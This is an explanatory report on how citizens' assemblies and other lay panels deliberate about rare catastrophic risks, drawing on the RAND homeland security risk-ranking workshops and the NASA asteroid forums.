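# Citizens' assemblies and public deliberation on catastrophic technological risks

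## What lay panels are and why unlikely catastrophes are hard for them

A lay panel is a group of people with no special knowledge of an issue who meet to learn about it, discuss it and give their view to whoever convened them. The modern versions date from the 1970s, when Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in the United States and Peter Dienel devised the planning cell, a similar small group, in Germany. Denmark added the consensus conference in 1987, starting with a panel on gene technology, and the American political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. The citizens' assembly came last, in British Columbia in 2004, according to Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter in a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 panels run by public authorities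 in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected members.

Fishkin argues in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* that a panel of non-experts can show what the public would want done if it had good information and time to argue. Experts can estimate what a technology will do, but whether the result is worth the danger is a question of values, and experts who settle it alone will most likely rely on their own. Dryzek, Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues (2020) likewise argue in *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* that knowing a great deal about a technology does not entitle anyone to make value judgments for everyone else.

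### From the question to the sponsor's reply

The sponsor first sets the question. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in another chapter of the OECD study, report that practitioners advise asking an open question in plain language, building the trade-offs into it and avoiding yes-or-no questions. The summary of that study, the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), recommends panels for value-laden and long-term problems and advises against them for urgent decisions, binary choices and national security. Catastrophic risks are long-term and value-laden, but nuclear war and engineered pandemics are also matters of national security. Sponsors do not always follow this advice. In 2017 South Korea asked 471 citizens a yes-or-no question, whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, and the government followed their recommendation.

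Sortition, or recruitment by lottery, usually takes two draws. Organisers send invitations to a large random sample, often 10,000 to 20,000 people, then draw the panel from those who volunteer, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, region and some measure of income or education. Few people accept these invitations. Bürgerrat's *How sortition works* describes a plan to draw 5,333 addresses for a German assembly of 160 seats, based on an expected response rate of 3 per cent.

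Volunteers are not a cross-section of the public, and correcting for this gives them unequal chances of selection. Suppose graduates make up 30 per cent of a population but 60 per cent of the volunteers. For the panel to mirror the population, the second draw must give each non-graduate volunteer three and a half times a graduate's chance of a seat. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that this kind of imbalance makes exactly equal chances mathematically impossible. One family of selection algorithms brings the chances as close to equal as the quotas allow. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes another, which maximises the entropy of the lottery, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible panels.

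No algorithm can select people who never replied to the invitation. DemocracySpot's *New publication*, a blog post on the limits of sortition, calls claims of representativeness unattainable and argues that the legitimacy of panels should rest on including people and keeping organised minorities from dominating. Some organisers try to balance opinions as well as demographics. Climate Assembly UK in 2020 chose members partly by how worried they were about climate change, while the French climate convention of the same period used demographics alone. Balancing opinions could matter a good deal for a panel on an unlikely disaster, since people who give up several weekends to discuss the end of civilisation may worry about it more than most people do.

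Organisers then prepare reading material, ideally overseen by an advisory board whose members disagree with one another, and invite experts and advocates to speak and take questions. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that experts appeared in 79 per cent of cases, but that members had the right to request information or call their own speakers in only 35 per cent. On most subjects, such as hospital closures, members can check what they hear against their own experience. No member has lived through a super-eruption, so nearly everything the panel knows about its likelihood comes from the people who wrote the briefing or chose the witnesses.

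Members then discuss the matter in small groups, usually with a trained facilitator who keeps confident speakers from taking over. At the end, assemblies vote, most often by majority, and dissenters may add a minority report, while members of a consensus conference look for wording that everyone can accept. Fishkin argues that a jury of 25 is too small for anyone to test whether it resembles the public or whether its changes of mind exceed chance, and that the search for agreement pushes people to go along with the crowd. His deliberative polls therefore collect opinions in confidential questionnaires before and after discussion. His objections are a good reason to prefer a poll for measuring how many people would accept a given risk, but a weaker one when the sponsor wants detailed proposals, because the members of a poll answer questions that somebody else wrote.

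Finally, under good practice, the sponsor responds to the panel's recommendations, which are nearly always advisory, and explains any rejections. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of the 55 cases for which they had data, and none in 11 per cent. Those 55 come from a collection of 289 cases and may overstate how often authorities follow the advice, because those that acted on it probably had more reason to keep a record.

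### Six formats

Four of the formats in the table below appear in the OECD study. Public dialogue is used mainly in Britain. *Public Dialogue*, a guide from the British participation charity Involve, describes workshops in which members explore their reactions to a question and normally make no specific recommendations. The government-funded programme Sciencewise has supported such dialogues since 2004 and requires each to have a clear link to a policy decision. In *Sciencewise*, Weeks (2026) credits a 2012 dialogue with easing the legal approval of a fertility technique that uses genetic material from three people, but Weeks directs the programme and so is not a neutral judge of its effects.

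Participatory technology assessment can mean any lay deliberation about technology. More narrowly, it means the day-long forums that the Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University runs with its partners. CSPO's *Participatory Technology Assessment* says that participants are not a statistically representative sample of the public; the organisers recruit for diversity instead. They also hold focus groups beforehand, giving participants little background information, to find public worries that an expert's list of questions would miss.

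| Format | People | Meeting time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 on average | 18.8 days on average, over about 11 months | Detailed recommendations, passed by vote |
| Citizens' jury | 12 to 24 in the original design; 34 on average | 3 to 6 days in the original design; 4.1 on average | Recommendations on a set question |
| Consensus conference | 16 on average | 4 days | Joint report, presented in public |
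| Deliberative poll | 226 on average | 1.6 days on average | Survey results before and after discussion |
| Public dialogue | 30 to several hundred | At least 2 days | Account of members' views and reasons |
| Participatory technology assessment | 80 to 100 per forum | 1 day | Ratings, rankings and written reasons |

The averages come from Česnulaitytė, and the assembly average rests on only six cases, several of them about constitutions or electoral systems. Many bodies that call themselves assemblies meet for a few days. Names are generally a poor guide to a panel's format, and Česnulaitytė reclassified five British and Canadian "assemblies" as juries. The hours matter more than the name, because a forum that divides a single day among several topics may spend less than an hour on an unlikely disaster.

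### Two hazards

In this report, a catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of their book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Title 6 of the U.S. Code gives no figure and covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The U.S. Code's definition of existential risk covers only extinction. The wider definition in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, includes a permanent dictatorship but not a disaster that killed most people if the survivors eventually recovered.

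Now take two invented hazards. Hazard A kills 100 people every year. Hazard B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, and otherwise kills nobody. The usual way to compare them is to multiply probability by deaths:

- Hazard A: 1 × 100 = 100 expected deaths a year.
- Hazard B: 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year.

B is ten times worse than A by expected deaths. But in a typical year A kills 100 people and B kills none, and over a century A kills 10,000 while B has about a 99 per cent chance of killing no one. Anybody who ranked the two from experience would therefore almost certainly put A first. Ranking them by the worst case would put B far ahead, because A would need 100,000 years to kill as many people as B can kill in a single year.

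A society cannot settle by arithmetic which of these measures it ought to use. One reason to use expected deaths is that they give every life the same weight. Another is that a country facing many hazards like B will sooner or later suffer one of them. A reason to put A first is that its deaths are certain, and a programme that halves them saves 50 people a year whom statisticians can count. A programme that cuts the chance of B by a tenth saves 100 a year on average, but in all likelihood nobody will ever see it save anyone. The worst case also matters in itself, because 10 million deaths at once might wreck the institutions that a recovery would need. Fishkin objects to leaving such choices to cost-benefit analysts because their method stands in for utilitarianism, one contested philosophy among several. So a panel that puts A first has not necessarily made a mistake, though it has if it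 took 1 in 10,000 to mean never.

The example also gives B's yearly probability, which is often unknown in real cases. B outranks A on expected deaths only if that probability exceeds 1 in 100,000. At 1 in a million, B would kill 10 people a year on average, and A would rank higher. For some natural hazards, the evidence is good enough to settle this kind of question. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the American government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) put the chance of a volcanic super-eruption at about 1 in 15,000 a year. They expect an asteroid some 300 metres wide, enough to devastate a country, about once in 100,000 years. The evidence is weaker for catastrophes that depend on human choices. The estimates they collected for a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80 per cent, and they call the likelihood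 of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. When estimates vary this much, the choice of which expert to invite can decide the ranking before the panel discusses it. Fishkin accepts that experts often cannot quantify the risks of new technologies, but he does not think this disqualifies the public. Someone has to decide whether to act without those numbers, and he sees no reason why it should be the experts alone.

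Counting future generations changes the comparison little unless B could lead to extinction. Ten million deaths are about 0.1 per cent of the world's population. If everyone else carries on, humanity's long-run prospects are much the same, and B is a catastrophic risk but not an existential one. But if B, when it occurred, had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to extinction, the yearly chance of extinction would be 1 in 10 million. Among the 8 billion people now alive, that adds 800 expected deaths a year to the original 1,000. Ord (2020) notes in *The Precipice* that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations. Even with only one million generations of 8 billion people each, the expected loss is 800 million future lives a year, which far exceeds A's 100 deaths and B's original 1,000. This result depends on the one-in-a-thousand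 guess, which nobody could check, and on the premise that people who never come to exist have lost something that ought to count.

Longtermism is the view that the well-being of future generations deserves very great weight, or on some versions priority, in what people do now. Its best-known practical conclusion follows from calculations like the one above. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. Longtermist donors and foundations may therefore spend on preventing extinction before they spend on hazards that kill people every year. Critics ask who chose that order. Future people cannot vote or object, so living people have to speak for them, and so far those people have mostly been a fairly small circle of philosophers, researchers and wealthy donors.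 Someone can accept the arithmetic and still think the public should have a say in how much weight the far future gets.

Lay panels are one place where the public could have that say, but a panel's report is evidence about rare catastrophes only if such a catastrophe was on the agenda, because members who never heard of hazard B have not judged it unimportant. What the report shows also depends on what the organisers told members about the probability (a figure, a range, a phrase such as "very unlikely", or nothing) and on the kind of decision the panel made, which might be a rank in a list, a ban, a call for more research or a demand for oversight. A panel that heard "1 in 10,000" and still put B below A either disbelieved the figure or rejected expected deaths as the measure. A panel that heard only "very unlikely" may have done neither.

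## Ranking national hazards: the American homeland security studies

In the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks, every member of a lay panel receives the same figures on each hazard, including its average deaths per year and the most deaths it could cause in a single event. The members then rank the hazards from most to least concerning. Anyone with the figures can check the panel's ranking against them.

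Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the method in the 1990s, after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had struggled to set its priorities. *Risk Ranking* (Webster, Jardine and colleagues, 2008) describes a 1987 EPA report which concluded that public perceptions were steering the agency's resources and that the public's priorities differed from those of its experts. About 50 state, regional and national panels then ranked environmental risks, according to *Setting Priorities among Risks* (2013) by Baruch Fischhoff, who helped to design the Carnegie Mellon method. The method was meant to improve on those panels. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complained that the panels had described risks in widely varying terms, and that nobody had tested whether the rankings were valid or whether a second group would reproduce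 them. Such tests hardly matter if the aim is to get people talking, but Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argue in *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* that an agency needs a tested procedure if it means to base regulation on a ranking.

### How the method works

Experts do the preparation. They define the hazards, choose the attributes that describe them (deaths, injuries, damage and so on) and write a summary sheet for each hazard, always in the same layout. Florig and colleagues built their first set of sheets around 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school. Lay people then do the ranking, in a session that lasts five or six hours in the version that RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* describes:

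1. Each member reads the sheets and ranks the hazards alone.
2. Each member decides how much each attribute matters, and the organisers calculate the ranking that follows from those weights.
3. Each member compares the two rankings, thinks about why they differ, and writes a revised one.
4. The group, usually 8 to 20 people, discusses the hazards and agrees on a joint ranking.
5. Each member writes a final ranking, which may depart from the group's.

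An example with invented numbers shows how the second step's calculation works. Suppose a panel compares three hazards on three attributes, and the organisers score each hazard on each attribute from 0 for the lowest value in the set to 10 for the highest.

| Hazard | Average deaths a year | Most deaths in one event | Yearly economic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| River floods | 60 (score 5) | 1,000 (score 0) | $5 billion (score 10) |
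| Dam collapse | 10 (score 0) | 41,000 (score 10) | $3 billion (score 5) |
| Heatwaves | 110 (score 10) | 5,000 (score 1) | $1 billion (score 0) |

One member gives average deaths half of the total weight, the worst event 20 per cent and economic damage 30 per cent. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives:

- River floods: 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.5
- Heatwaves: 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.2
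- Dam collapse: 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5

Another member gives the worst event 60 per cent of the weight and the other two attributes 20 per cent each. On those weights the dam collapse scores 7.0, floods 3.0 and heatwaves 2.6, so the dam moves from last place to first, although both members accept the same facts. The calculation also exposes inconsistencies in one person's judgements. Somebody who says that the worst event matters most, but first ranked the dam last, has to change the stated priority or the ranking, or explain why they differ.

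Several groups had tried the method before anyone applied it to homeland security. In a study of the school risks with 218 professional risk managers, participants' direct rankings agreed reasonably well with those calculated from their weights. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004), in *Ecological Risk Ranking*, had 23 lay people rank ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county, this time with environmental harm among the attributes. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) reports a test in a Chinese city, where five groups of eight or nine people ranked local environmental hazards. Much as in the United States, members were satisfied, their direct and calculated rankings matched, and agreement grew during the session. These tests of consistency are useful, but people who had all read the same misleading sheet would pass them too.

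### Twenty-six people and ten hazards

Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis applied the method to homeland security in 2012, with funding from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They chose four natural hazards (earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes and pandemic influenza), four kinds of terrorist attack (a nuclear detonation, bombings, anthrax and cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure) and two kinds of accident (industrial chemical releases and oil spills). In *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, Lundberg and Willis (2015) explain that they wanted hazards that differed in cause, frequency and scale, and that the set is neither exhaustive nor representative. They stopped at ten because longer lists confuse people.

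Each four-page sheet opened with a summary and a table of 17 attributes. Five attributes covered health, including average deaths a year and the greatest number of deaths in a single event. Seven covered economic, environmental and social harm, such as the number of people driven from their homes and the disruption of government. The other five covered whether the hazard was natural or human-made, how far individuals could control their exposure, how soon the health effects appeared, how well scientists understood the hazard, and how uncertain the figures were. The remaining pages explained how the hazard harmed people, who was exposed to it and what the authorities were already doing about it.

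The table did not list the chance of an event in any one year, though a careful reader could roughly estimate it. The sheet on nuclear terrorism listed an average of 200 deaths a year and between 100,000 and 800,000 deaths in the worst case. If every detonation killed that many people, the yearly chance would be between 1 in 500 and 1 in 4,000.

Lundberg and Willis had to base the figure of 200 on expert opinion about the likelihood of an attack, data from the Second World War and models of a bomb's effects, because no terrorist has ever detonated a nuclear weapon. For tornadoes, they could average many years of records. They report that the highest published estimate for some hazards was more than a thousand times the lowest, and that the ranges for average yearly deaths overlapped in 26 of the 45 possible pairs of hazards. They add that a yearly probability may not describe a terrorist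 attack well, because an attack results from somebody's decision. Any ranking by expected deaths, including the one in the table below, therefore depends on their best guesses.

Lundberg and Willis recruited most participants through online advertisements and four through parent-teacher organisations, and paid each $100. Eight met in Pittsburgh in October 2012, and two groups of nine met in the Los Angeles area that November and December. The researchers selected for variety in age, sex, race and education, but this was a convenience sample, not one drawn by lottery. Seventeen of the 26 had at least a bachelor's degree, roughly twice the share among American adults at the time, and nobody over 40 with only a high-school education applied. The results show what some Americans conclude after an afternoon with good figures, but they do not represent the views of the country as a whole.

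The table shows their final ranking next to the death figures from the sheets. A lower mean rank means greater concern. The last column comes from a 2013 national survey in which respondents ranked the same hazards.

| Hazard, in the workshops' final order | Average deaths a year | Most deaths in one event | Place by average deaths | Mean rank, workshops | Mean rank, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
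| 1. Pandemic influenza | 4,000 | 300,000–2,000,000 | 1 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 2. Hurricanes | 40 | 2,000–4,000 | 4= | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 3. Earthquakes | 100 | 5,000–20,000 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 4. Tornadoes | 40 | 300–700 | 4= | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 5. Terrorist nuclear detonation | 200 | 100,000–800,000 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 6. Terrorist bombings | 10 | 200–2,000 | 7 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 7. Industrial chemical accident | 8 | 3,000–20,000 | 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
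| 8. Oil spills | 1 | 200 | 9 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 9. Anthrax attack | 20 | 3,000–20,000 | 6 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| 10. Cyber-attack on infrastructure | 0 | 0–10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.0 |

In complete rankings of ten hazards, the average ranks must add up to 55, but RAND's published workshop averages add up to 58.3, so differences of a few tenths between hazards are not worth interpreting.

The participants' ranking follows average deaths closely, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Its correlation with deaths in the worst single event is only 0.58, even though participants named that attribute among the three that concerned them most. Pandemic influenza is highest on both measures. It accounts for about nine in ten of the expected deaths across the ten hazards, and it is the only one whose worst case runs into the millions. These participants readily ranked a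 rare disaster first when the figures for it were large and mostly undisputed.

The nuclear detonation ranked fifth and the anthrax attack ninth, each three places below its rank by expected deaths. The nuclear detonation seems to have ranked lower because some members doubted that such an attack was likely, even though the sheets gave it twice the average deaths of earthquakes and five times those of hurricanes or tornadoes. Some pointed out that only a state, the United States, had ever used nuclear weapons, and that it had done so in wartime. Others thought that weapons spread and improve, and that a terrorist would get one sooner or later. Fifth place is an average of these opposed views. The three groups ranked the hazard third, first and sixth, and individual ranks were spread fairly evenly over the whole scale.

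Disbelief explains the anthrax result much less well, because the three groups agreed on it, ranking anthrax ninth, tenth and ninth. They ranked oil spills higher, although the sheets listed one death a year from oil spills and 20 from anthrax. They must have considered something besides deaths, most likely environmental damage, which the sheets rated high for oil spills and low for anthrax. Someone who thinks public money should save as many lives as possible will call this an error. A participant could answer that 19 lives a year, on a very uncertain estimate, do not outweigh ruined coastlines every few years, and nothing in the figures shows that answer to be wrong.

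### Learning or conformity

Members of each group agreed more at the end of the session than at the beginning. RAND reports that the average correlation between any two members' rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in Pittsburgh, from 0.44 to 0.54 in one Los Angeles group, and from 0.15 to 0.54 in the other. The rise from 0.44 to 0.54 is small enough to be due to chance.

Lundberg and Willis attribute the growing agreement to learning. Participants said that they had known little about the hazards beforehand and had learned most from the attribute exercise and the discussion, and they gave their groups an average of 5.2 out of 6 for considering different opinions. Their final rankings also matched the harms described on the sheets at least as well as their first ones had. However, the group's joint ranking predicted a member's final ranking better than the member's own first ranking did, with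 regression coefficients of 0.66 and 0.36. This could mean that members learned from the discussion or that they went along with the group. Fishkin's worry about small groups that work towards agreement applies here, and asking people whether they felt free to disagree does little to settle it. The fifth step does at least record dissent, which a consensus report normally would not.

The researchers also looked for signs that recent or local events had swayed participants. Hurricane Sandy struck the east coast between the Pittsburgh session and the two in Los Angeles, and a chemical spill happened on the morning of the third session. Neither event detectably moved the rankings in the expected direction, and participants in earthquake country were not detectably more worried about earthquakes. But with eight or nine people in a group, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

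### The same hazards in a national survey

In May 2013 RAND surveyed 528 members of its American Life Panel, an internet panel weighted to match the national population, about the ten hazards. Respondents saw a short summary and a table of data for the hazards, but they were not shown a calculated ranking and did not discuss the hazards with each other.

Survey respondents were far more worried about attacks than workshop participants were. Terrorist bombings, sixth in the workshops, came first in the survey with a mean rank of 3.3, and cyber-attacks rose from last place to fourth. Hurricanes and earthquakes each fell by about two and a half ranks on average, and so did pandemic influenza, although it still came third. Respondents also disagreed with one another more than the workshop participants did. The correlation between the survey's order and average deaths was only 0.35. Respondents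 with personal experience of a hazard ranked it higher, by almost three places for hurricanes.

In *Examining the effectiveness of risk elicitations*, Lundberg and Willis (2019) interpret the contrast using psychologists' distinction between System 1 and System 2 thinking. They argue that the survey engaged System 1, which is quick and draws on experience, while the workshops engaged System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They conclude that the method works as intended and produces better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias.

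The data only partly support that conclusion, because the two groups differed in much besides how long they deliberated. The survey respondents were a cross-section of the country, while the workshop participants were a small, well-educated set of volunteers. The dates also differed. The survey opened three weeks after two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, which alone could explain why bombings ranked first. A cleaner test would split one random sample in two and give one half the workshop and the other the questionnaire in the same week.

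Ranking bombings above hurricanes reflects a bias that deliberation ought to correct if the respondent overestimates how common bombings are, but not if the respondent thinks murders are worse than an equal number of deaths in a storm. The workshops asked people to attend to consequences for the nation as a whole, which may have discouraged that moral judgment as well as the factual error.

The survey respondents, who answered quickly, ranked the most destructive attack in the set, the nuclear detonation, second, which matches its rank by expected deaths. The workshops ranked it fifth after deliberating. The survey respondents may not have been weighing expected deaths, since they ranked nearly every kind of attack high. Still, a general finding of "less bias" cannot be assumed to hold for rare catastrophes without checking each one.

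### Officials and national risk registers

*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes how DHS used its own version of the method to rank threats that physically cross the border, including terrorism, smuggled drugs and weapons, illegal immigration, counterfeit goods, diseases, pests and invasive species. The analysts had too little time for a full calculation from attribute weights, so they considered a ranking by overall judgment. But Susel and colleagues point out that a ranking does not show whether the first item is a hundred times worse than the second or hardly worse. They therefore added a step that turned the ranking into a ratio scale, on which a risk with twice the score is twice as bad, and used the scores to identify the threats that scored far above the rest.

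Their point applies to the lay workshops, where pandemic influenza and hurricanes finished half a rank apart although the sheets gave influenza a hundred times as many deaths a year. A panel would have submitted the same list whether it thought influenza slightly worse than hurricanes or a hundred times worse. Because rankings hide most of the difference between a catastrophe and an ordinary disaster, a sponsor who wants to know how much weight lay people put on a catastrophe needs to have them score the hazards or divide a budget among them.

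The border threats overlap too little with Lundberg and Willis's ten hazards for an item-by-item comparison of lay and official judgment. DHS's 2014 strategic review allows a cruder comparison. It named six main drivers of risk, four connected with terrorism and one with natural disasters, whereas the workshop participants ranked natural hazards in the top four places. Lundberg and Willis think DHS should reconsider the balance between the two, but warn that the views of 26 volunteers are a weak basis for changing it. The ranking also leaves out cost, so the department could agree that hurricanes are the greater concern and still spend more on counterterrorism if an extra dollar prevented more harm there.

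No government appears to have used a lay panel to draw up its national risk register, the official list of the gravest hazards a country faces. In Britain, the Cabinet Office compiles the register from assessments by government departments and outside experts. A network of research institutes carries out the Dutch assessment, and in New Zealand officials coordinate the work across ministries. The Dutch method tries to account for public values, but Lundberg and Willis consider its way of doing so of limited validity.

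DHS adopted much of the preparation that the method requires but left the public out. For its strategic review, it gave experts hazard descriptions similar to those on Lundberg and Willis's sheets, but skipped the structured ranking. For a later assessment, *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) set out a procedure in which DHS committees reviewed the choice of hazards and attributes at every stage. The "stakeholders" it consults are parts of the department. Participants in the lay workshops favoured having an organisation like DHS use their rankings, rating their approval at 4.5 out of 6 on average.

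### Who chooses the list

Experts chose the ten hazards, the 17 attributes and every figure on the sheets, and critics may fairly ask how much was left for the public to decide. Fischhoff concedes most of the premise, arguing that any measure of risk builds in values that favour some interests over others. For example, counting deaths treats every death alike, while counting lost years of life gives more weight to the deaths of the young. To address this, he would include every outcome that people might care about, state which values each measure contains, and let users see how the result changes with the assumptions.

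Lundberg and Willis followed that advice fairly closely. They took their attributes from research on what troubles people about disasters, including feelings of dread and lack of control, which a casualty count would miss. They gave both average and worst-case deaths so that participants could decide for themselves which should matter. They also published their estimates and reasons so that others could replace any figure they disputed. Participants seem to have used the attributes, since all of them reported considering at least ten and half reported considering 15 or more.

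This answers the charge of narrowness better than the charge that the sheets influence participants. Webster and colleagues ran a modified version of the method on six food-safety problems with 29 members of the public and 21 experts, and concluded that the framing of the attributes seemed to influence people's choices more than anything else. Even a well-designed sheet unavoidably affects the ranking. Running the exercise twice, with sheets written by people who disagree, would show how large the effect is.

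The reply does not address the choice of hazards. Participants could and did dispute the figures for nuclear terrorism, but they could not rank a hazard that was missing from the list. Lundberg and Willis left out nuclear war between states, engineered pandemics and super-eruptions. The official 2018 list has 28 entries, including volcanoes and biological weapons but not asteroid impacts or AI. One criterion for inclusion was whether DHS is responsible for reducing the risk, which is sensible for planning the department's own work but poorly suited to finding out what the public fears most. Letting a panel nominate two or three hazards of its own before the experts write the sheets would take little extra work.

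The 17 attributes also omit harm "borne by future generations", which Fischhoff's slides mention among the reasons people might have for treating some deaths differently from others. The omission made little difference in 2012, because none of the ten hazards threatened human extinction. If the list included an engineered pandemic or a large asteroid, this attribute could decide the order, since by longtermists' calculations nearly all of the expected loss would fall on people not yet born.

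## American day-long forums on asteroids and solar geoengineering

In November 2014, 186 people attended forums held a week apart in Phoenix and Boston to advise NASA on how to look for dangerous asteroids and what to do if one were heading for Earth. Asteroid impacts are rarer than any hazard on the homeland security list, which did not include them. ECAST (Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology), a network of universities, science museums and think tanks, had proposed the forums in response to a public request from NASA for suggestions. In September 2018, largely the same organizers ran two forums on research into solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Both exercises used participatory technology assessment, but the second dealt with a technology that might itself do damage rather than one that would protect people from a natural danger.

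### How a forum day works

ECAST based its format on World Wide Views, a series of citizen forums in which people watch a video, discuss it and vote on multiple-choice questions. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) describes two steps that the organisers added. Participants could send questions to NASA experts during the discussion and read the answers on a screen, and each table of six to eight people wrote a joint plan before its members voted individually. Several ballots also asked for written reasons, which are more informative than the vote totals. Only one researcher sorted these reasons into themes, so it is unknown whether another would have sorted them the same way.

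Participants applied in response to advertisements, press notices and social media posts. The organisers chose from 466 applicants, favouring groups that were scarce in the pool, such as older people and those with little schooling. They gave low priority to space enthusiasts, whose views NASA already knew. The selected participants were diverse but not representative of the country. About 58 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the national share, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by three to one, although conservatives were the larger group nationally.

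The morning had two 90-minute sessions, on finding asteroids and on stopping them. The afternoon dealt with human spaceflight.

### Finding asteroids

The briefing packet explained that astronomers had already found well over 95 per cent of the "planet-killers", asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and that none of these was likely to threaten the Earth in the next few centuries. They knew much less about smaller ones that could destroy a city or a region. In 2013 an undetected object about 20 metres wide had exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured some 1,500 people. Congress wanted NASA to find 90 per cent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and NASA was likely to miss that target. Participants then chose among three ways of searching:

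- Keep the existing telescopes, at $10–20 million a year: 3.8 per cent put this first.
- Build more telescopes on the ground, at about $50 million a year for several decades: 8.1 per cent.
- Launch one or two space telescopes, at roughly $500 million each, to find nearly all hazardous asteroids within a decade: 88.2 per cent.

Participants mostly argued that a space telescope would cover the whole sky and that everyone on Earth would benefit, so other countries should help pay. One woman in Phoenix said the real waste would be buying a cheaper system that was less likely to work. Participants at another table described the telescope as insurance. Only three of the 27 groups asked whether the money could be found, and one of those also questioned how serious the threat was.

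This vote may show little, because people tend to pick the best equipment when they are not paying for it. Tomblin and colleagues raise this point themselves. Eighteen tables mentioned cost, but most of them discussed who should pay, and the organisers could not tell whether participants had considered what else the money might buy. The cards on the tables also left out the yearly chance of an impact and the likely number of deaths, which participants would have needed to work out whether the telescope was worth its price.

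A rough calculation suggests that a new telescope was worth the money. RAND estimated that one 300-metre asteroid hits Earth every 100,000 years. If such an impact killed 10 million people, that would average 100 deaths a year. A $500 million telescope that worked for ten years would cost $50 million a year, or $500,000 for each expected death prevented, assuming that any asteroid it found could be stopped. This is cheap by the standards of most safety regulation. Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its asteroid initiative* likewise calls NASA's request for money modest if asteroids pose an existential risk. But astronomers had already found nearly all the asteroids big enough to pose such a risk, so a new telescope would mostly add protection against regional disasters.

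Participants compared planetary defence with other aims only once, in the afternoon, when they ranked seven possible goals for a NASA mission. It ranked level with advancing science and developing technology for human spaceflight, and well ahead of the other four. Participants were not asked whether it deserved more money than, say, flood defences.

### Stopping one

For the second session, the organisers described four responses. Civil defence means warning people, strengthening buildings and preparing evacuations. A kinetic impactor is a heavy spacecraft that rams the asteroid to change its course. A nuclear explosion could push the asteroid aside or break it up. A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that flies beside the asteroid for years and slowly pulls it off course with its slight gravity. Participants could choose several responses or none.

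All participants voted on how to respond to a small asteroid due in four years, first as described and then with changes to its size, odds of impact and likely impact site. Half of them then considered an asteroid that could devastate a continent, while the other half considered one that could devastate the whole planet. The table gives the percentage choosing each response in eight of the ten scenarios.

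| Asteroid | Warning | Chance of impact | Civil defence | Impactor | Nuclear | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–100 m | 4 years | 75% | 75.5 | 66.8 | 56.8 | 3.8 |
| 25–100 m | 4 years | 25% | 72.3 | 62.0 | 41.0 | 6.0 |
| 500–1,000 m | 4 years | 75% | 60.6 | 41.8 | 85.8 | 4.9 |
| Continental damage | 20 years | 50% | 43.3 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 2.2 |
| Continental damage | 20 years | 10% | 44.4 | 48.9 | 41.1 | 21.1 |
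| Planet-killer | 20 years | 10% | 40.4 | 47.8 | 70.2 | 6.4 |
| Planet-killer | 20 years | 50% | 42.6 | 43.6 | 74.5 | 6.4 |
| Planet-killer | 50–100 years | 10% | 24.5 | 42.6 | 39.4 | 14.9 |

RAND puts the chance that a 300-metre asteroid hits the Earth in any given 20 years at about 1 in 5,000. Even the lowest probability in the table is about 500 times that, so the votes show what people would want once astronomers had found a probable threat. The telescope vote is better evidence of their views on a remote one.

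Still, the table shows how participants weighed probability against scale. When the chance of a continental disaster fell from 50 to 10 per cent, support for nuclear weapons dropped by 32 points and a fifth of the group would have done nothing. When the chance of a planet-killer rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the votes hardly changed. Somebody who multiplied probability by deaths would want the strongest response even to a 10 per cent chance of losing most of humanity, so this does not necessarily show indifference to the odds. The order of the questions may also have contributed, because one group heard 50 per cent first, so that 10 per cent came as a relief, while the other heard 10 per cent first.

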